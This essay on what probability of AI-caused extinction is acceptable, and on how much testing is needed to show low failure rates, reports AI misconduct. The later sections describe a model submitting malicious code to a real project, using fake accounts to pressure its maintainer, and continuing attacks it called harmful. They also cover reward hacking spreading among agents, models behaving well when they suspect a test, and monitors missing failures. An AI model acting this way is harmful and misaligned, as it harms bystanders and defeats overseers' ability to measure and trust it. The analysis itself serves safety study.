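Suppose an activity has a one-in-100-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 80 expected deaths. But extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Kent makes a rough guess at how many, assuming that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with ten billion people at a time, each living for 100 years:

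10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 lives.

If future people count too, the expected loss from the same activity rises from 80 lives to a billion. This makes extinction about ten million times worse, so Kent's limit falls from 10^−15 to 10^−22 per year.

Kent gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today, whereas economists often discount the future. In Kent's scenario, 100 million people are born each year. If a birth counts for 1% less for each year it lies in the future, all future births add up to 100 million / 0.01, or ten billion. The people born over the next billion years would then count for no more than those alive now, and including them would tighten the limit on the acceptable probability of extinction by a factor of two instead of ten million.

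One reason to discount future lives is that they may never exist anyway. This is a better reason than their distance in time, because it is hard to see why a child born in 2300 should matter less than one born today. If asteroids, wars and everything else gave humanity a constant 0.1% chance of extinction per year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and the expected number of future lives would be about 100 billion. An AI catastrophe would still be much worse than eight billion deaths, but not ten million times worse.

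Kent accepts that many people won't count future lives at all. To test whether someone does, Kent asks whether a disaster that killed almost everyone but left the planet habitable would be far worse if it also killed the last few survivors. The looser of Kent's two limits applies to anyone who says no.

### Russell's limit for AI

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as reasoning that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. According to PC Gamer, Russell has also testified that the human race would accept a risk closer to one in 100 million per year. His figures are guesses about what people would accept, based on an analogy instead of a survey.

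The analogy has two weaknesses: one suggests that the limit for extinction should be stricter, the other that it could be looser. First, Russell makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, though extinction would kill vastly more people. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, keeping expected deaths equal would require an extinction limit of about one in eight trillion per year. Second, Russell's meltdown limit of one in ten million per year is already strict. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. Applying Russell's ratios to that figure gives an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

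Russell says that today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Given his limits on acceptable risk, this implies an extinction risk of about 0.1% per year, or nearly 10% over a century. A 10% risk within a decade would exceed those limits by about ten times as much.

The stricter end of Russell's range matches an older proposal called the "asteroid test", which physicists discussed during the collider debate. The test allows an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent reports that many thoughtful people find this reasonable, but he disagrees because an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of old age. The asteroid risk may also be avoidable, since people are working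 on ways to deflect asteroids.

### The Compton constant

Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant". This is an estimate of the risk, and AI developers would also need a limit on how much risk is acceptable, as Compton supposedly had.

To work towards an estimate, the researchers had AI models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat a "Guard". In one, the Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard has to spot it. The researchers measured how performance in each role varied with a model's capability. They then calculated the chance that oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still, and so on.

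Oversight often failed. The best chain of overseers succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game, when the last model was 400 points stronger on a rating scale borrowed from chess. At that gap, the weaker player normally wins about 9% of the time. The highest figure came from a debate game that a judge could win half the time by guessing. These were simple games between models that the researchers had told to act as adversaries, so the results aren't estimates of the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic tests will provide one. Even that estimate would not be a probability of extinction, because losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone.

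They also point out that a single probability isn't enough if the danger recurs. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of escaping control for good. If a new generation arrives every year, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after about 6.6 years. If one arrives every ten years, that takes about 66 years. A government could therefore reduce the risk over a lifetime by slowing the arrival of new generations, even if it couldn't make any one of them safer.

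### Growth in exchange for risk

Kent concedes that these very strict limits don't account for the benefits of taking the risk. A benefit can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible. The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how large a risk might be worth taking.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year they use it. People can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth. Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of use therefore raises consumption by 10%, while the risk of death is equivalent to losing 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. So the AI is worth using at first. But as people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable relative to further growth. They should stop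 when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

When people should switch the AI off depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Suppose that doubling someone's income halves the value to them of another dollar. Then they should switch it off once consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is 0.67, so they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

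Suppose instead that doubling someone's income cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was. People should then stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4.4%. Both assumptions are within the range economists commonly use, so the model can't be used to settle whether a 10% risk is acceptable. It is more useful for working out what someone who accepts a 10% risk has to believe about the value of being rich.

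Jones also considers an AI that lengthens lives. The longer lives raise the acceptable risk considerably, even for people who care little about more money, because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

Jones has also studied how much society should spend to reduce the danger. In simulations using many assumptions, *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk* puts the best amount at more than 8% of GDP on average, about twice the figure it gives for spending on limiting Covid-19. Even modest concern for future generations makes the best amount much higher. Spending nothing makes sense mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. People who would tolerate a large risk if they had no choice may therefore still want to spend a lot to reduce it.

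### A risky operation

The most permissive argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill you, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The disease in his analogy is ageing, which superintelligence might cure.

In the simplest version, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live for about 1,400. Building it then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them all is below

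1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even Yudkowsky's 50% bar is strict by comparison. But 97% is only the break-even point between building superintelligence now and never building it, and people could also wait until it is safer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population, so even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models account for discounting, the declining value of extra years and progress in safety. Under many assumptions, the best policy in these models is to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

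The break-even risk depends heavily on the estimate of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also depends heavily on the decision to count only people who are alive now. Their extra years would amount to about 10^11 lives of 100 years each, which is a millionth of the future that Kent imagines. If those future lives count equally and humanity would otherwise last that long, a risk much above one in a million is no longer worth taking.

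Superintelligence might also protect people from other causes of extinction, but this can't justify a large gamble if those dangers are small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also looks for the highest risk that a benevolent planner would tolerate, collects some estimates. As of March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three percentage points. If they are right, an AI that removed every other danger would lower the risk by about two points. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates, one in six overall and one in ten from AI, would put that reduction at about seven points.

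### People who never agreed

A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from AI. For this reason, Russell uses the Russian roulette comparison that Bostrom rejects. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell accuses technology companies of playing Russian roulette with the whole human race.

People would also have good reasons to answer differently. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, somebody with 10 years left would gain from the gamble at any risk below 67%, while a child with 80 years left should refuse anything above 20%, a conflict that an average would hide. The people most likely to profit from AI companies are also a small minority of those who would die if things went wrong. HSE sets stricter limits for the public because of this kind of imbalance.

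Unanimous consent can't be the standard, though, because at least one person would object to almost anything. Waiting also harms people, such as a patient with an incurable disease who might very much want to take the risk but can't take it alone. Most people think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an existing one, which is a good reason to put the burden on those who want to build superintelligence. A vote would be better than a decision by a few companies, even if it exposed many people to a risk they had voted against.

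### The limits and the estimates

The limits are easier to compare as expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now.

| Whose limit | Highest probability of extinction | Counted over | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, counting future lives | Below 1 in 10^22 | Year | Under a trillionth |
| Kent, counting people alive now | Below 1 in 10^15 | Year | Under 0.00001 |
| Russell | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | Year | 8 to 80 |
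| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | The bomb tests | 24,000 |
| Jones, if extra money loses value quickly | 4.4% | 4.5 years | About 350 million |
| Jones, if it loses value slowly | 33% | 40 years | About 2.6 billion |
| Bostrom, simplest case | 97% | One decision | About 7.8 billion |

In September 2026 many people learned how high some insiders' estimates of extinction risk are. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, then wrote that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell,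 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low and was describing what could happen without proper safeguards.

Axios also reported the statement as researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI kills everyone, which leaves out nearly everything that made it alarming.

Other prominent people have given similar numbers. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* lists 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though these estimates are for catastrophic harm, which needn't mean extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, but "meaningful" could mean 1% or 50%.

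Hubinger's 10% is about a million times Russell's looser limit when both are expressed as annual rates. It is more than twice the total risk that is acceptable in Jones's model if the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, but less than a third of the acceptable risk if that benefit falls slowly. So two people who agree with Hubinger about the danger could still disagree about whether to run the AI.

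We can't tell from someone's estimate of a risk whether they find it acceptable. Suppose Hubinger thought that safety work at Anthropic reduced the world's risk from 12% to 10%. He could consider both numbers outrageous and still do the work. Fortune reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies are in a similar position. He thinks each of them would like to stop racing but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them. That may explain why they continue, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable to anyone else.

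### "Big bang, low bar"

Perhaps nobody needs to settle on an acceptable probability of extinction before acting. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies this to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. Price objects that the editors dismissed the danger without anything like the certainty that dismissal requires.

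The burden of proof is therefore unequal. Emergency room doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. The same reasoning should have stopped the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold and advised NASA to wait. NASA officials said they were "appalled" by the advice, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

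Price also suggests a number based on commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year and 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. Price calls this rate "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. It is crude because an airliner carries only a few hundred people and aviation continues after a crash. With eight billion people, even a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths each time someone takes it.

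One objection is that the principle could forbid almost anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger says he will use magic powers to kill a trillion trillion people unless you give him your wallet. Even if you give his story only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected deaths come to a trillion, so you should hand it over if you go by expected value. Similarly, anyone who can invent a sufficiently terrible disaster could block any technology.

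Price replies that decision makers have to rely on experts to separate serious warnings from silly ones, and that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people give are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer to anyone who accepts an estimate anywhere near 10%. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion, because Price doesn't say where a probability becomes too small to matter. Kent's limit of 10^−22 is much more vulnerable to the objection, because people could hardly rule out risks that small for any new technology.

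The principle is also about taking a risk seriously, which might mean funding research or preparing to stop AI development. A 1% chance of extinction easily justifies both. Whether it justifies actually stopping depends on how much we would lose by doing so and whether a measure that sacrifices less would work nearly as well.

### Is one number enough?

If the estimates are little more than guesses, comparing them with a limit may give a false sense of precision. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If the other sides are like these, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But the star you have seen only shows that the probability is at least one in six, which Lohn calls the "belief". If all three unseen sides have stars,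 the probability is four in six, which Lohn calls the "plausibility". The gap between the two comes from not knowing what is on the unseen sides.

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this to a study in which a group of worried experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The 25% could come from an expert who has strong evidence on both sides, a quarter of it pointing to extinction, or from one who has almost no evidence, with 0.1% pointing to extinction, 0.3% pointing against it and 99.6% unknown. The belief and the plausibility of extinction are both 25% for the well-informed expert, but 0.1% and 99.7% for the one with almost no evidence.

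Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help a government choose between paying for more research and acting on the evidence it already has. The government would still need to set a limit, and it would also have to decide how to treat ignorance. With a limit of 4.4%, the ignorant expert's AI would pass if the government looked only at the belief and fail if it looked at the plausibility. With Russell's limit it would fail either way, so the distinction matters less for very strict limits.

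The economist Tim Harford is more doubtful about estimating the probability of extinction. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he explains that good forecasters define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait to see what happens, which he calls "not wholly satisfactory" for human extinction. People can also make forecasts to attract attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

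Harford describes a project that could make the estimates somewhat more useful. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is helping to run a system in which AI models forecast disasters ranging from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Smaller disasters happen often enough that some of the forecasts can be checked. The models estimate the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. A good record on small disasters would be some reason to trust these figures, though extinction might come about in a completely different way.

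Harford is right that knowing the risk wouldn't tell anyone how to reduce it. But people deciding whether to build something this dangerous have to judge how likely it is to kill them. A rough estimate is often good enough because the proposed limits are so far apart. Someone who accepts Russell's limit doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 20%, since both exceed it.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who is uncertain about the risk, tries to reach a view. He recalls that his earlier objections, such as that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone, were the kind that occur to people when they first think about the subject. He wants people who dismiss the risk on such grounds to learn the standard replies and answer them. He doesn't argue for any particular probability, though he notes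 that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles.

Gowers has nevertheless agreed to advise a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the mathematicians instead removed 0.1% of a 10% risk, they would save about 800,000 lives on average, which would still be a good use of their time.

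## How much evidence a low rate requires

Estimates of extinction risk are partly guesswork because nobody can run the experiment many times and count the outcomes. Developers can measure most other failure rates by running many tests and counting the failures. A run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it never proves that the rate is zero. Lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many failure-free tests.

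### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 divided by the number of trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

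A single failure raises the limit to the rate p at which one failure or none would happen only 5% of the time. Setting x = n × p and solving e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05 gives x ≈ 4.74, so the limit is 4.74/n. The same method gives 6.3/n after two failures.

| Rate to establish | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for a clean run, if a trial is an hour of use |
|---|---|---|---|
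| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 340,000 years |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If a developer plans 3,000 tests but extends them to 4,740 after seeing one failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 can pass either with no failures in the first 3,000 tests or with one failure there and none in the next 1,740. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

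The last row is aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Demonstrating it with test flights would take 340,000 years with one aircraft, or 34 years with 10,000. Language models are much quicker to test, because a trial can be a single request. A service that handles a billion requests a day would reach three billion trials in three days, but someone would then have to check all the answers.

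Stricter limits are impractical to verify even at that speed. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a billion requests allows a failure rate of about one in a trillion. Establishing that rate takes three trillion requests without a failure, which is 3,000 times as many requests as the deployment itself would handle.

### What testing alone can't establish

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli studied programs whose target failure probability is between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. They concluded that establishing such a rate statistically would take an impractically large amount of testing, and they rejected two ways of avoiding that testing.

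One way to try to reduce the testing needed is to use a reliability growth model. Programmers fix each fault when it appears, record how the gaps between failures lengthen, and extend the trend into the future. But the faults that remain near the end rarely cause failures. Finding a fault that causes a failure once in 100 million hours takes 100 million hours of testing on average, so following the trend that far saves very little testing.

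Developers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version can work when another fails. This helps much less if the versions fail on the same inputs, and different programmers may make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing by direct testing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion inputs requires running both on three billion inputs, as many as a single program would have needed. A developer who relies on watchdog models to check an AI agent has the same problem.

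Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, agreed that testing couldn't establish such low rates. They observed that engineers sometimes can't build a system that meets very strict requirements, but more often can't demonstrate that they have built one. Their claim is about what the methods of the time could verify, and it leaves open whether the software was good enough.

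They also explained the limit in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. Let λ (lambda) be the failure rate per hour, and suppose that every value of λ seems equally likely at the start. A system with rate λ runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). If it does, high rates become less plausible, and the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

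t/(t + s).

A program that has run for a year without a failure has only an even chance of getting through the next year without one, and the same is true for any other length of time. To have a one-in-100-million chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it would need to have run for a billion hours without a failure. If the prior favours low failure rates, with a density proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the failure rate, the chance of getting through the next year rises from 50% to 71%.

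In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Safety standards do not fully reflect this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, even though, according to another part of the standard, such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. For a function in constant use, the strictest level means a rate of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which would take 34,000 years of testing to establish.

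### Conservative Bayesian inference

The even odds come from knowing almost nothing in advance. Engineers usually know more; for example, they may have records of similar systems that the same team built. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only the few beliefs they can defend. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor considers every prior that fits those beliefs, updates each one with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment. It argued that safety claims will continue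 to rely partly on expert judgment because some uncertainty about them is inevitable.

Suppose the threshold is one failure in 10,000 requests. From records of similar systems, an assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most one in 100,000, and has no other beliefs about it. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, because a system that is only slightly too unreliable is the hardest to catch.

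Now suppose the system handles 8,300 test requests without a failure. That has a 92% chance of happening if the rate is one in 100,000 and a 43.6% chance if it is just above one in 10,000. The assessor's confidence that the system meets the threshold is therefore at least

(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.436) ≈ 95%.

The rule of three would have required 30,000 requests for the same confidence. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 33,000, more than under the rule of three, because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor hasn't justified.

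The method helps much less when the threshold is very strict. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion per hour and the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most one in ten billion. Reaching 95% confidence would still take about 95,000 years of testing, and a single year would leave the assessor's confidence at 90%. Almost all the confidence in such a claim has to come from whatever justified the prior.

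### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of a model's rare failures without waiting for them to happen. One technique, importance sampling, makes failures artificially common and then corrects for the increase. Suppose one input in a million triggers a failure. A tester chooses inputs so that the trigger comes up one time in ten, which is 100,000 times its normal rate, and counts each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. In 1,000 trials, the tester sees about 100 failures, which count as 0.001 of a failure. Dividing that by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of about one in a million.

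Inputs that trigger a rare failure are difficult to find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on small models, where they could run billions of inputs to find the true probability. The rare event was the model producing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) that came up less than once in 100,000 inputs. Two of the methods used importance sampling. Two others fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculated how often that distribution would lead to the rare token.

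Importance sampling usually did better. In one model, its two versions had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 5.8 for the methods based on internal activity and 6.5 for guessing the same probability every time. But the best method depended on the inputs. In another model, the version that adjusts each input token separately scored 6.8 on hexadecimal characters, while the version that changes whole inputs step by step scored 2.0. On English words, they scored 1.6 and 3.3 respectively. A developer who can't check the true probability wouldn't know which version to trust.

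*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes where both approaches fail. For the rarest events, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the event, so its estimate is zero, the most dangerous error it could make. It also requires the exact probability of every input, which is unknown for real conversations. Methods based on internal activity tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, because they treat parts of that activity as independent when they aren't, and because extreme values are more common than the fitted distribution predicts.

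The paper's alternative is to approach the failure in stages. Suppose a score measures how close a model came to the failure. The tester finds the score that one input in ten exceeds, then generates more inputs above that score and finds the higher score that one in ten of those exceeds. Eight such stages lead to an event with a probability of one in 100 million, and each stage may need only a few hundred or a few thousand runs. The result depends on near misses leading towards the failure, which they would not do if a hidden password made the model misbehave.

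*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that also works in stages and doesn't need access to a model's internals. The researchers used it on ten open-weight models and on commercial models available only through an online interface. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever they ran both. They claim accuracy only over that range, although the method can produce much smaller estimates. They are right to limit the claim, but nobody has checked the smaller estimates, which are the ones testers need most.

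*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of rarity. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it can answer a question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, collect answers from it, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, asking the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers. Each estimate covers only one question, so it doesn't account for which questions people will ask.

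Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory for that part, which engineers also use to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. They measure how quickly test queries become rarer as their probability of causing a failure rises, then extrapolate to larger batches. For instance, if the worst query in a batch of 100 typically has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, and the worst in a batch of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the worst in a batch of 10,000 might have a one-in-1,000 chance.

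The forecasts rely on test queries and real ones coming from the same source. If users start asking about something new, the old curve may not apply. Jones and colleagues suggest checking how well each curve fits and whether the test queries include enough of the extreme ones. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, so that a developer could see the risk growing and stop. In their view, searching deliberately for bad queries is no substitute, because a search can turn up failures too rare to matter and miss common ones it wasn't designed to find.

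### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that test inputs come from the same source as real ones. If the tests leave out 1% of real use, the system could fail every time in that 1%, so 30,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit on the overall failure rate at slightly over 1% instead of 0.01%. Attackers make this worse because they can choose their inputs.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. The worst behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

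Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation for the institute. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. A tester who had only asked the model questions would have badly underestimated the failure rate.

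The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would try to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short, from the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
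| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

By the rule of three, GPT-5.5's clean record puts its rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But the 500 runs were five repeats of each scenario. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add nothing, and the limit is 3/100, or 3%. Between these extremes, the effective number of independent runs is

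n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, the 500 runs are worth about 167, and the limit is 1.8%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, when tests may be correlated and other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence in a system can fall as failure-free runs accumulate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails independently on one request in 100,000. The alternative is a shared fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance of making every request in the test fail, and otherwise causes no failures. A system with the shared fault would almost always pass a test of any length, whereas independent failures should eventually appear. After 100,000 requests without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the lower, independent failure rate drops to 77%, and after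 300,000 it drops to 31%.

More tests of the same kind won't help this assessor, but evidence about how failures are related might. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative limits from an assessor's beliefs about correlation without assuming that tests are independent.

There is also reason to doubt that errors are independent when AI agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the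 others. The error rate in a team could therefore be far higher than the rate measured on single agents.

Testers also have to recognise failures. If a monitor catches only half of them, a clean record of n runs gives a limit of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. False alarms cause less trouble, but they can far outnumber rare failures. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million runs, and people would have to check them all to find a single real failure.

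A count of incidents can easily miss some, as happened when Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

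A model's own reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these cases, because the model had convinced itself that its actions were acceptable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes one, so it doesn't rely on human or AI judges. This makes the count much more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

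A test result applies only to the version tested. A developer who had applied GPT-5.5's limit of 0.6% to its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have been wrong by a factor of about 12. Even for GPT-5.5, the result may not hold. Its reasoning suggests that practical obstacles usually stopped it from attacking, so it might attack more often with better tools, even if its training stayed the same.

### Models that recognise tests

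Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one run out of 300, which puts its rate below about 1.6% if the runs were independent, and Opus 5.5 never tried. But the newer models' reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs.

The improvement could come from better training or from models behaving well because they think they are being watched. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

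Clean test runs are weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 30 of 300 clean runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in those cases is about 10% instead of 1%. If it recognises every test, even 300 million clean runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so what it says is an imperfect check. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but when the researchers asked what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time.

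Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured rate, because a model may attack targets it thinks are fake more readily than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

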